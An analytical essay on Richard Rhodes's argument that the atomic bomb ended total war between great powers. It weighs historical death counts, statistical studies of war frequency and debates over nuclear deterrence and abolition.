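# Richard Rhodes on man-made death and the atomic bomb as the end of total war

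## What Rhodes argues: mass killing by states and the limit set by the bomb

Richard Rhodes, born in Kansas City, Kansas, in 1937, is an American journalist and historian. His best-known book, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), won three of the main American prizes for non-fiction, including a Pulitzer. It runs from the early physics of the atom to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, with long passages on the two world wars. He wrote three more histories of nuclear weapons: *Dark Sun* (1995) on the hydrogen bomb, *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) on the arms race, and *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010) on the years after the Cold War. In *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become a cult classic among people who work on AI.

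Most of the book is narrative, but in the epilogue Rhodes considers the roughly 100 million people whom human violence had killed in the twentieth century. He argues that the bomb limits killing on that scale because it makes war between great powers (the few states strong enough to fight a world war) too destructive for anyone to win. He has repeated the claim ever since. He also wants states to abolish all nuclear weapons, a position more consistent with his argument than it first appears.

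### The count of the dead

The number comes from Gil Elliot, a Scottish writer who published *Twentieth Century Book of the Dead* in 1972. Elliot counted man-made deaths, which he defined as deaths from organised human violence or from the hunger and privation it causes. His count includes soldiers who died of shell wounds, civilians who starved in besieged cities and prisoners who died of typhus in camps. It excludes deaths from earthquakes and ordinary epidemics.

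Elliot's total of 100 million includes people killed by their own governments as well as those killed in fighting between armies. A weapon that deters states from attacking one another has no obvious power to prevent killing within a state's own borders. The monograph *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century* gives a higher figure of about 231 million for the whole century, counting everyone "killed or allowed to die by human decision".

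Rhodes blames mass killing on the industrial nation-state. He was struck by the organisation of the First World War, which found the men, moved them to the front and kept the guns supplied. Milam, in *Book Review* (2026), quotes Rhodes calling this organisation the "efficient software of the Great War" and its end result "the manufacture of corpses". No authority stood above the states to settle their quarrels, so each put its factories and laboratories to work on winning.

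The Second World War went further. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to all combatants not to bomb civilians. By 1943, as Rhodes recalled in *On Dropping Bombs* (2015), American aircraft were bombing German cities, and by the spring of 1945 Japanese ones. Rhodes says air forces invented area bombing to give their crews targets they could hit. One raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people in six hours. The scientists had hardened too. When some of them discussed poisoning German food with radioactive material, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, advised against trying it unless they could poison enough to kill half a million men. This was total war, in which states mobilise their whole society and treat the enemy's whole society as a target. Rhodes sees the atomic bomb as a product of total war that then set a limit on it.

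### The argument in steps

Pieced together from the book and from Rhodes's later statements, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. War grows deadlier as states apply industry and science to it. With no court above them, each side has reason to use whatever its factories and laboratories can supply.
2. The atomic bomb puts the destruction of a total war's last months into one device, which a single aircraft (and later a single missile) can deliver.
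3. Two states that both hold such devices can destroy each other however the fighting goes. Neither can win a large war.
4. States therefore lose the power to settle their largest disputes by force.

In a 2015 essay, Rhodes stated his premise about escalation as a basic principle of serious violence: "you escalate as much as necessary to win a victory". Doyle (2015), who had spent nearly seventeen years at Los Alamos, replied that long before 1945, states often held back from such escalation because they feared losing. Rhodes can accept this, because his argument requires only the largest wars to escalate, and those that began in 1914 and 1939 did.

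Other things Rhodes says are harder to reconcile with the idea that one device can do the work of a whole campaign. He told Patel that everything up to the hydrogen bomb looked to him like "an escalating gradient". Incendiary raids had already burned out every Japanese city of more than 50,000 people, apart from the few that planners had held back, and an American official who flew over Hiroshima after the war saw the same grey broken roof tiles he had seen in Tokyo. Although one atomic bomb did roughly what a fleet of firebombers could do, Rhodes argues that the ratio had changed. One aircraft with one bomb now did the work of some 400 aircraft with thousands of bombs, and an air force could still send hundreds of aircraft. He adds that no shield stops every warhead, and that one or two are enough.

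Some people who inspected the ruins drew the opposite lesson. Paul Nitze, who worked on the official American survey of the bombing and later shaped nuclear policy for decades, compared Hiroshima with Tokyo and concluded that a country could fight a war with these weapons. Rhodes, in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2007), called this a category mistake and blamed it for much of the arms race. Nitze's conclusion is still awkward for Rhodes's argument, because it shows that an able man could stand in Hiroshima and fail to see that large wars were over.

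The claim that nobody can win a nuclear war is partly about what leaders believe, and Rhodes has some evidence of that belief. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a decision that brought even one bomb down on one city of one's own country would be a catastrophic blunder. Nikita Khrushchev said that when he first learned what the Soviet arsenal could do, he lay awake for three nights and slept again only after telling himself he would never use it. Rhodes reports finding similar statements from every Soviet leader after Stalin. But these politicians were speaking outside a crisis, often years afterwards, and their governments also had very different war plans. By the official estimate, one early American plan would have killed 285 million people, including Chinese people even if China had not joined the war.

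Rhodes regards the loss of the power to settle disputes by force as an injury to the state itself. In 1986 he described the paradox that the bomb destroys the nation-state by making it defenceless. A government arms itself to protect its people, its rival does the same, and both populations end up exposed to an attack that no army can stop. He was blunter in 2023, telling Joseph Walker in *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that nuclear weapons had taken from national powers "their ultimate sovereignty, which is the ability to make war".

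### Bohr's complementarity and the open world

Much of this comes from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. Others had come close to the idea before him. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs, and a world government that follows their use, in a 1914 novel. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned that no shelter could withstand such a bomb and that the only protection was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable damage in return. Bohr thought the bomb's consequences went well beyond national defense. The Nation's *A Colder War*, a review of *Arsenals of Folly*, quotes his view that the world was in "an entirely new situation that cannot be solved by war".

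Bohr understood the bomb through complementarity, a concept he had introduced into physics. An electron behaves like a wave in some experiments and like a particle in others. No single experiment shows both, yet a full account needs both descriptions, so Bohr called them complementary. In Bohr's view, the bomb threatens general destruction, and that threat gives every state a motive for peace that no state had before, so the hope of peace cannot be separated from the danger. A smaller bomb would have been just another weapon, which explains why Bohr, when he reached Los Alamos, asked Oppenheimer whether the bomb was really big enough.

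A motive for peace is not enough to secure it, however, and Bohr saw secrecy as the obstacle. A government that cannot see into its rival's laboratories has to assume the worst and build. He proposed an open world, in which states give up secrecy so that none can build weapons unseen. He wanted the United States and Britain to raise the matter with the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished and the Soviets were racing to match it. He took the proposal to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Churchill disliked it from the start, and Roosevelt, who had seemed friendly, sided with Churchill that September.

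Rhodes thinks Bohr foresaw the whole course of the Cold War. According to Rhodes, Bohr hoped that statesmen would "adjourn the game when the stalemate revealed itself" and skip the dangerous moves in between. Instead, the superpowers made those moves, reached the standoff without a formal agreement, and kept their secrets, so only half of what Bohr hoped for came about. The other half, openness, is the subject of the book's last paragraph. There Rhodes presents science, a community that crosses borders and depends on publishing its results, as a working model of a different political order. The closing words are "Bohr's open world".

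The least developed part of Rhodes's argument is how mutual fear would lead to openness. A government that fears a rival's bomb has as much reason to hide its own as to show it, and in the forty years before Rhodes wrote, governments had mostly hidden theirs.

### What Rhodes added after 1986

In the 1986 text, Rhodes warned that major war among nuclear powers would be "self-defeating", in the words Milam quotes, and that the pendulum that once swung between peace and war would now swing "between peace and national suicide". Nine years later, in *Dark Sun*, he treated the limit as an observed fact. He wrote that nuclear fission had created a region where the old rules of war no longer applied, and that this region had spread until it excluded everything except civil wars and limited conventional wars. In his foreword to the twenty-fifth anniversary edition of the 1986 book, he returned to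 sovereignty, arguing that states claim a right to nuclear weapons to defend their own independence, but the weapons endanger everyone regardless of borders.

In a 2015 essay, Rhodes wrote that man-made deaths had dropped from a high of fifteen million in 1943 to between one and three million a year after 1945, and had stayed at that level. He called this "nothing to be proud of" but also "no small achievement". His image of the bomb as a package holding a war's final months also comes from this essay. Speaking to Walker in 2023, he gave a slightly lower range of one to two million a year and compared it with the roughly six million people who die each year from smoking. He said nuclear deterrence explained the drop better than anything else he could see, though in the same answer he called the theory of deterrence "not a very strong theory". He seems to mean that plain fear of destruction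 deters war, even though the elaborate doctrines are weak.

Even if every number is correct, the figures may not be comparable. The 2015 sentence is about man-made deaths and the 2023 one is about deaths from war, although both include the Holocaust in the 1943 peak. If the category narrows between the peak and the plateau, some of the fall comes from the change in what is counted. Rhodes also says that the yearly toll began to decline after 1943, two years before Hiroshima, and he dates mutual deterrence from the first Soviet test in 1949, so the bomb cannot have started the decline. It might explain why no later peak followed, and that is the claim worth testing.

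Rhodes has also changed his mind about Japan. His original research led him to believe that the atomic bombings shortened the war. In the 2015 essay he wrote that newer work in Japanese, American and Russian archives gave the bombings a secondary role, and that the Soviet attack in August 1945 was the turning point for Japan's leaders. This removes one piece of support for his larger thesis, since the only use of the bomb in war is no longer a clear example of its power to end one. The effect on the thesis is limited, however, because it concerns two nuclear-armed rivals who can each destroy the other, and Japan in 1945 could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

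### Abolition and delayed deterrence

Rhodes credits nuclear weapons with the end of world war, but he wants them eliminated. He said at the Carnegie Council that he had argued for this since his first book on the subject. He told Walker that humanity had "inoculated the world against world-scale war" at the risk of destroying the entire human world. That arrangement has to hold every year, through every false alarm. The weapons also spread, and Rhodes writes in *The Twilight of the Bombs* that "As long as any state has nuclear weapons, others will seek them" (quoted in the Washington Times, 2010). Since even a small power with a few bombs can do a superpower unacceptable harm, he thinks the superpowers have the most to gain from eliminating nuclear weapons.

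Rhodes also thinks nuclear weapons could be abolished. In October 1986, the same year his book came out, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate all of them. The talks failed because the two leaders disagreed over whether the United States would confine work on its planned missile shield to the laboratory for ten years.

Rhodes reconciles abolition with deterrence through an idea he credits to the former senator Sam Nunn, who calls it "delayed deterrence". Deterrence, if it works at all, depends on the certainty of retaliation and hardly on its speed. In 2007 both sides still kept missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. If they took the warheads off the missiles and stored them nearby, a counterstrike would take hours. It would take days or weeks if the warheads were moved farther away, and months if they were dismantled.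 Eventually no weapons would exist, but people would still know how to build them, so an attacker who cheated would still face nuclear retaliation about a year later. On this view, great-power war ended because of the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, which nobody can abolish, and keeping that knowledge in the form of warheads is dangerous.

The mechanism is much older than Nunn's name for it. In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind it. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines, its enrichment plants and the reactors that could make plutonium for bombs. The planners did not believe that inspectors could police governments that ran their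 own plants. If only the authority could run them, any national plant would itself be evidence of cheating. They also wanted to distribute the authority's plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, everyone would know what it was doing, and other governments could seize the plants on their own territory and do the same. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused it.

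Rhodes's version depends even more on openness because the material is so easy to hide. He told an audience in 2007 that the plutonium for a bomb would take up about as much room as a drinking glass, and no number of inspections can guarantee finding it. He relies instead on "everybody watching everybody else", which puts Bohr's idea of an open world to practical use. If a state cheats anyway, the others would try diplomacy, then a conventional war against it, and only then rebuild their nuclear weapons, which he says would at worst return the world to where it is today.

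This may be too optimistic, because a year's delay in rearming deters only if no country can secretly start early. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that a disarmed world in which many countries stood ready to rearm would be tense, since in any crisis the first to finish a few bombs could threaten the others or attack their plants. Rhodes conceded that the group of former officials then working on abolition, including Nunn, had no detailed answer for the last stage, when every country has to go from five weapons to none. He suggested keeping a small reserve of dismantled weapons under international control, with the parts stored in different places so that nobody could steal a whole one.

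## What the death counts show

Rhodes's curve of man-made deaths peaks in 1943, then falls to a low level and stays there. Whether the record matches this curve depends on which deaths scholars count. Their definitions differ, and the choice of definition can shrink the peak or add a second one during the postwar peace.

### The newest yearly totals

For recent decades, most researchers rely on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project whose record of armed conflicts goes back to 1946. Its staff count people killed directly by organised violence, but not those who die of the hunger and disease that follow. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at about 244,600. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), attributes about 153,000 of these deaths to conflicts that involved a state. Another 76,500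 were civilians killed by governments or armed groups in one-sided attacks, more than five times as many as the year before, largely because of massacres in Sudan. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people. PRIO uses the Uppsala data, and Our World in Data, a website that charts public statistics, draws on both institutes, so neither provides an independent check on UCDP's figures.

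Uppsala ranks 2025 as the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but its total is only a quarter of the lowest figure in Rhodes's range of one to three million deaths a year. If Rhodes means direct killing, he sets the post-war level too high and understates how far deaths fell. His range presumably includes many people who died of hunger and disease in war zones.

The fall in deaths is steeper relative to the world's population, which grew from about 2.3 billion in 1943 to about 8.2 billion now. Fifteen million deaths in 1943 came to roughly 650 per 100,000 people. Three million today, the top of Rhodes's range, would be about 37 per 100,000, and the Uppsala total for 2025 comes to 3 per 100,000.

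The level is low but has not been flat. PRIO gives 188,000 deaths for 2024, so the toll rose by nearly a third in one year. Uppsala's researchers counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, more than in any year since 1946. Eight of those were between states, up from two in 2023.

### Famine, battle deaths and the Taiping war

In China's Great Leap Forward, the forced collectivisation campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958, officials took grain from villages based on invented harvest figures. Some 30 million people died in the famine of 1959–61, with estimates running from about 15 million to 45 million. Thirty million deaths over three years is ten million a year, which is two-thirds of the 1943 peak in absolute numbers and about half of it per head. If the count includes hunger, Rhodes is wrong to say that man-made deaths have stayed low in all the years since 1945. Inference's *The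 Best of Times* makes the same objection to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence of all kinds has declined.

Rhodes could answer that hunger belongs in the count only where organised violence causes it, and that no army was besieging Chinese villages. But officials beat peasants who hid food, sometimes to death, which looks like organised violence. Excluding the famine would also mean excluding similar deaths before 1945, such as the deaths of several million Soviet peasants in 1932–33. It is also unclear whether to count the two to three million people who died in the Bengal famine of 1943, the peak year.

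Counting only battle deaths avoids the problem of famine, but it also removes most of the wartime peak. The Correlates of War project, the American dataset behind most statistical work on war, lists 16.6 million battle deaths for the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, put deaths of all kinds at about 73 million. Over six years, these totals average 2.8 million battle deaths and about twelve million deaths of all kinds a year. The battle-death average falls within the range Rhodes gives for peacetime. It is still eighteen times the 2025 figure for conflicts involving states, even though that figure also includes civilians caught in the fighting. The decline therefore remains when only battle deaths are counted, but it is much smaller.

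Rhodes has also described the rise in deaths from the eighteenth century to 1943 as nearly exponential, but the Taiping war does not fit that pattern. A rebel state fought China's Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864, and *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, cites a total toll in the tens of millions. Even 20 million would mean about 1.4 million deaths a year in a world of some 1.25 billion people. That rate is more than 100 per 100,000, three times what Rhodes's upper figure would represent today, and by most counts the yearly toll then fell until 1914. However, only about 100,000 soldiers were killed in action in the Taiping war, so it looks far smaller by that measure. The largest wars grew larger before 1945, but Spagat and colleagues find that new wars began less often between 1900 and 1950, at about one a year, than in the nineteenth century, at about 1.5.

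The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of US nuclear policy, included a chart with a curve much like Rhodes's. It shows wartime deaths as a share of world population since 1600, with a steep drop after 1945. According to POGO's *Gambling on History*, the chart cites the Defense Department's historical office as the source of its data. *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022) traces the design to a 1990s chart that carried a cartoon of an infantryman, and reports a failed attempt to reproduce either version from its stated sources.

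The columns are also misleading because each one before 1900 totals a hundred years of deaths, while the later ones cover much shorter periods. At the same yearly death rate, a column for 1946 to 1999 would be about half as high as one for a full century. With equal intervals, the share of people killed in war after 1945 resembles that of many earlier periods. Rhodes avoids this error by comparing single years, but the corrected chart poses a difficulty for his argument because it shows comparably low death rates long before the bomb existed.

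### How likely is the peace by chance?

A real drop in deaths could still be luck. If world wars start independently of one another at a constant average rate of r per year (a Poisson process), the chance of no world war in t years is e^(−rt). At two world wars per century, or r = 0.02, the chance of none in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 is e^(−0.02 × 81), or about 20%, so the peace would be moderately good luck. At the 1900–1945 rate of two wars in 45 years, the chance falls to e^(−3.6), or about 3%, and most statisticians would suspect that something had changed.

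| Years used to set the rate | World wars | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 2 in 45 years | 3% |
| 1900–1945, treating both wars as one conflict | 1 in 45 years | 17% |
| 1701–1945, adding the War of the Spanish Succession, the Seven Years' War and the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon | 5 in 245 years | 19% |
| The whole twentieth century | 2 in 100 years | 20% |
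| 1816–1945 | 2 in 130 years | 29% |

The formula does not determine which baseline to use. The 45-year baseline covers little besides the two wars and the uneasy years around them, so using it treats the worst stretch of modern history as normal. The twentieth-century baseline errs in the opposite direction, because more than half of it is the period of peace being tested. Going back to 1701 avoids both problems but requires judging which older wars were world wars.

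The 20% figure is the chance of 81 peaceful years if nothing changed in 1945, not the chance that nothing changed. The rival idea, that world war became impossible after 1945, makes the peace certain. The record therefore favours the rival idea by five to one at the 20% figure and by about 37 to one at the 3% figure. A five-to-one ratio is some evidence for the rival idea, but not enough to convince someone who began as a firm sceptic.

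### Statistical studies of the war record

The calculation above uses only a handful of wars, and statisticians who use all of them have to account for an enormous range of sizes. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates his 2018 analysis of the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823–2003. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at 1.53, which means that if a hundred wars pass some threshold of deaths, about thirty will pass a threshold ten times as high. A few very large wars then account for most of the deaths, and long runs without one are ordinary.

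To see how ordinary the post-war quiet was, Clauset simulated histories with no trend in them. He kept the years in which the real wars began but drew each war's size at random from the historical list. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has ten of these from 1914 to 1939 and five from 1940 to 2003. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the second period. By his estimate, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. He expects a war as deadly as the Second World War about once in 161 years. His test favours chance as an explanation in one respect, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the series, whereas Rhodes's claim requires one that starts in the 1940s.

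Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting some of the victims of Stalin's and Mao's governments. Their model accounts for the fact that no war can kill more people than exist. For the larger conflicts, they estimate that the true average toll is about twice the recorded one, since a short record is likely to miss the worst cases. Wars with at least ten million dead come 133 years apart on average, or 52 years apart if each toll is scaled to today's population. They conclude that the decades since 1945 are too few to show a change in either direction. Spagat replied in *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015) that a real decline could go undetected for the same reason. If the average gap had lengthened from 100 years to 500 in 1945, detecting the change would take centuries of data on the timing and size of wars.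 He would also consider other evidence, such as the spread of democracy and trade.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was the most pessimistic. For *Only the Dead* (2019), he used two centuries of Correlates of War data to examine separately how often states start conflicts and how deadly those conflicts become. He found no long-term decline in either, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). A passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) says the median rate of new conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then dropped by more than half. Braumoeller estimates that if states keep fighting fifty wars a century, the chance of a war that kills over 1% of humanity in battle within a hundred years is about 13%.

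Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied 95 wars from the same project and did find a break. In a change-point analysis, researchers try each year as a dividing line, fit one distribution of war sizes to the wars before it and another to those after, and choose the year with the best fit. Nygård and colleagues modelled wars of all sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars, and found that the most likely year was 1950. The date is uncertain, since an earlier analysis by members of the group, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had pointed to 1965. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) revisits the question and adds data on how often the word "anti-war" appears in print, though only to illustrate a method.

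Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used different techniques in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* and also found a change around 1950, along with others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. Both world wars fall between the changes of 1910 and 1950. This pattern is equally consistent with a new era of peace after 1950 and with a return to something more usual after forty abnormal years.

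Some of the disagreement is about whether to adjust battle deaths for population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no decline in raw battle deaths but a probable decline from 1947 in the risk that a given person dies in battle. Clauset objects to such rates because they assume that wars grow with world population, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and colleagues compare them to homicide rates, which are useful alongside the totals. The rate is the right measure of how dangerous war is to an ordinary person, but a much poorer measure of how likely states are to start a large war.

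The choice of dataset may matter more. For the nineteenth century, the Correlates of War project counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes that century look calmer than it was and hides any later decline. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. If wars had kept starting at the 1800–1950 rate, about 82 would have begun in the following 61 years. Only 49 did, and the probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000. However, gaps in the Correlates of War data can also exaggerate a decline. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020) lists wars after 1945 that the project missed, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961.

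The Project Mars result is weaker for larger wars. Four wars since 1950 have killed more than 100,000 soldiers in action, compared with seven between 1900 and 1950. But the entire nineteenth century had three, so wars of that size have been about twice as frequent since 1950. The list also ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Spagat and colleagues calculate that their finding for wars in the top quarter by size would be cancelled if four such wars occurred in the twenty years after 2011, and they judge that the war in Ukraine is almost surely one of that size.

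These studies pool wars of many kinds, while Rhodes's argument is about great powers. Fazal (2025), in *Is War in Decline?*, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945, although war in general may not have. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* follows the great-power wars of Western Europe from 1495 and finds that they were becoming less frequent well before 1945. In that region, at least, the decline in frequency began before the world wars, even as the largest wars grew deadlier.

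## Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

Even if great-power war has declined, the cause is still uncertain. Walker asked Rhodes whether the Long Peace, the absence of world war since 1945, was a nuclear peace, one caused by nuclear weapons. "I don't know what else you'd call it," Rhodes answered. His evidence came mostly from two wars that nuclear powers lost.

### Lost wars and the conventional alternative

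Rhodes told Walker that the United States could have "paved the place" with hydrogen bombs in Vietnam, but accepted defeat because the Soviet Union and China backed the North. He gives the same explanation for the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, where the United States and China backed the other side. He calls this "deterrence squared", because the patron's nuclear weapons protect a client that has none.

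At least one document supports Rhodes on Vietnam. In a secret 1967 study for the Pentagon, the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues considered using small nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They warned that if the Soviet Union or China responded by giving the Vietnamese communists nuclear weapons, American bases would make excellent targets, which is very close to Rhodes's mechanism. But they also found few targets in the jungle worth a nuclear weapon, which explains the restraint even without a Soviet or Chinese threat.

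The Afghan case is weaker. The United States later fought a war there, from 2001 to 2021, and lost without using a nuclear weapon. Pakistan sheltered the Taliban's leaders, but no nuclear power offered to retaliate for them. France gave up Algeria in 1962, two years after testing its first bomb there. If nuclear powers accept defeat whether or not the enemy has a nuclear patron, the patron cannot explain much about why they accept it. Fear of a wider war did keep American troops from invading North Vietnam, but some of that fear was of a conventional war. American leaders remembered how Chinese armies had entered the Korean War in 1950, fourteen years before China had a bomb.

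The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), built a general argument on fear of that kind. He points out that crediting the bomb with preventing a third world war assumes that there would otherwise have been one. He gives several reasons to doubt this. People who had lived through a war that killed some 50 million did not want to repeat it. The only two states able to start another were victors, each comfortably dominant in its own sphere. Soviet doctrine emphasized subversion and revolution over invasion. Both governments believed that, with or without nuclear weapons, a small war between them could grow into a long one that neither could bear.

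Mueller considers the case that worried Western planners most, in which the Red Army overran Western Europe. He argues that the Soviet Union would then have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop American industry. Stalin knew what that industry could do, because it had sent him 409,526 trucks, 16 million pairs of boots and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Mueller compares nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and conventional war to jumping from the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who wants to live will avoid both.

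Robert Jervis replied to Mueller in the same issue with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He agreed that conventional war is terrible, but thought Mueller had missed three differences. The first is scale. Most people in the defeated Axis countries survived the war, and many went on to prosper. The second is that nuclear war would ruin both sides. The Allies were not destroyed in 1945, and Soviet leaders may well have thought their gains in power and prestige worth the losses. The third is speed. A government in a conventional war can watch its losses mount and offer terms, whereas a nuclear war might do its damage in hours.

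Jervis concedes that if both sides were certain a conventional war would last for years, there would be little chance of one. He and Mueller therefore disagree about how often leaders persuade themselves that a war will be short. Mueller himself says that the governments that began both world wars had persuaded themselves of this, and Jervis adds that Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967 did win quickly. Jervis is more convincing on this point, because it is much harder to imagine a quick victory with few losses over a state with hundreds of missiles.

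Walker raised a version of Mueller's objection with Rhodes, asking whether the horror of firebombing was already such a strong deterrent that nuclear weapons added little. Rhodes disagreed. He said air-power theorists had hoped since the First World War that bombers could break a whole society, but bombers could not carry enough to do it until the atomic bomb.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Rhodes's revised view, from 2015, that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. Stalin had planned to invade Manchuria, where Japan kept about a million men, on 15 August, but after Hiroshima he moved the date up to the 8th. Rhodes adds that the bombs gave the emperor a reason to step into politics and call for surrender. As Mueller would expect, the approach of a great power's army matters more in this account than the destruction of cities. Rhodes could reply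 that the bombs of 1945 were tiny compared with later ones, but then his thesis would be about hydrogen bombs and missiles, and the nuclear peace would begin in the 1950s.

### Comparing pairs of states

Arguments from single cases depend on guesses about what leaders would otherwise have done. Robert Rauchhaus, in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), tried to avoid such guesses by using all the cases at once. His data covered pairs of states, year by year, for more than a century, ending in 2000. For each pair in each year, he recorded whether both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and whether the two had a military dispute or a war. He then used a form of logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of war change with one factor while others, such as distance and alliances, stay fixed.

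When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply, but the odds of lesser disputes did not. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely. The first result looked like strong support for Rhodes's argument.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). Earlier work implied, implausibly, that a pair of nuclear states was about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. The number came from a statistical problem called separation. If no nuclear pair in the data fights a war, the best-fitting estimate of the effect is infinitely large, and the software stops at an arbitrary huge value. Using methods that handle this problem, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, either in wars or in smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear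 state had more low-level conflict but no more wars. They think this is because states widen their interests after getting the bomb.

The absence of a significant effect does not mean that there is no effect, because the evidence is very thin. Excluding the three pairs among the United States, Britain and France, the first five nuclear powers had accumulated 283 pair-years by 2000, counting each year in which both members of a pair had tested a bomb. If such rivals would go to war once in a thousand pair-years without the bomb, the chance of no war at all over that period is about 75%, so peace would have been likely anyway. If they would go to war once in a hundred, the chance falls to 6%. The result depends on how warlike Moscow and Washington would have been without the bomb, which Mueller and Jervis were already debating.

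Another limit is that states in danger are the most likely to want nuclear weapons, so nuclear pairs differ from other pairs even before they build any. Treating pairs separately also ignores allies, although both world wars spread through alliances. In the formal model in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), no set of alliances is stable if it rests on nuclear weapons alone. The model needs trade, or something like it, to explain why so many states without the bomb also live in relative peace. Rhodes told Walker that two nuclear rivals make a stable arrangement, but that China's build-up is turning it into a much less stable arrangement of three.

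### Smaller wars under the nuclear shield

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller war.

India and Pakistan both tested bombs in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India took about two months to drive them back, and its air force stayed on its own side of the line. More than a thousand soldiers died, so by the usual definition this was a war between two nuclear states. Rhodes told Patel that Pakistan had come up with a new argument about deterrence, in which a state fights a conventional war and relies on its nuclear arsenal to keep the other side from escalating. He calls this "terrifying" and believes the two countries came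 very close to a nuclear exchange before American diplomats intervened. He also believes Vladimir Putin has since copied the method in Ukraine.

Using nuclear weapons as a shield for conventional war is less new than he thinks. Jervis reported in 1988 that some observers already saw the nuclear stalemate as a shield for Soviet interventions in Africa. Jervis also listed the fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973. The war in Ukraine is new in its size.

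The war in Ukraine is also the best test of Mueller's argument since he made it. Russia in 2022 was not a satisfied power, few people alive remembered 1945, and Russia's conventional forces were not strong enough to frighten NATO. In ScheerPost's *Putin is already using his nuclear weapons* (2022), Daniel Ellsberg, who once worked on American nuclear war plans, said that US air power would have a good chance of winning a conventional war there. He thought this made intervention more dangerous, since Putin had perhaps 1,500 tactical nuclear weapons and would be tempted to use some to escape defeat. NATO governments sent arms but kept their own forces out. Most of the causes Mueller listed had weakened or gone, and the great powers still did not fight each other. In *Pax Americana Is a Myth*, Mueller (2020) relies more on a general aversion to war, which might also explain Western caution.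 President Biden had ruled out sending American troops before the invasion began. Even so, the nuclear explanation fits this case better than Mueller's.

Russia's nuclear weapons have also let it continue the war. They have not stopped Ukraine, which has none, from striking deep inside Russia or sending troops across the border in 2024. In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that Russia had apparently considered using one or two nuclear weapons when parts of its front seemed about to collapse. He added that in most war games, the fighting continues after such an attack.

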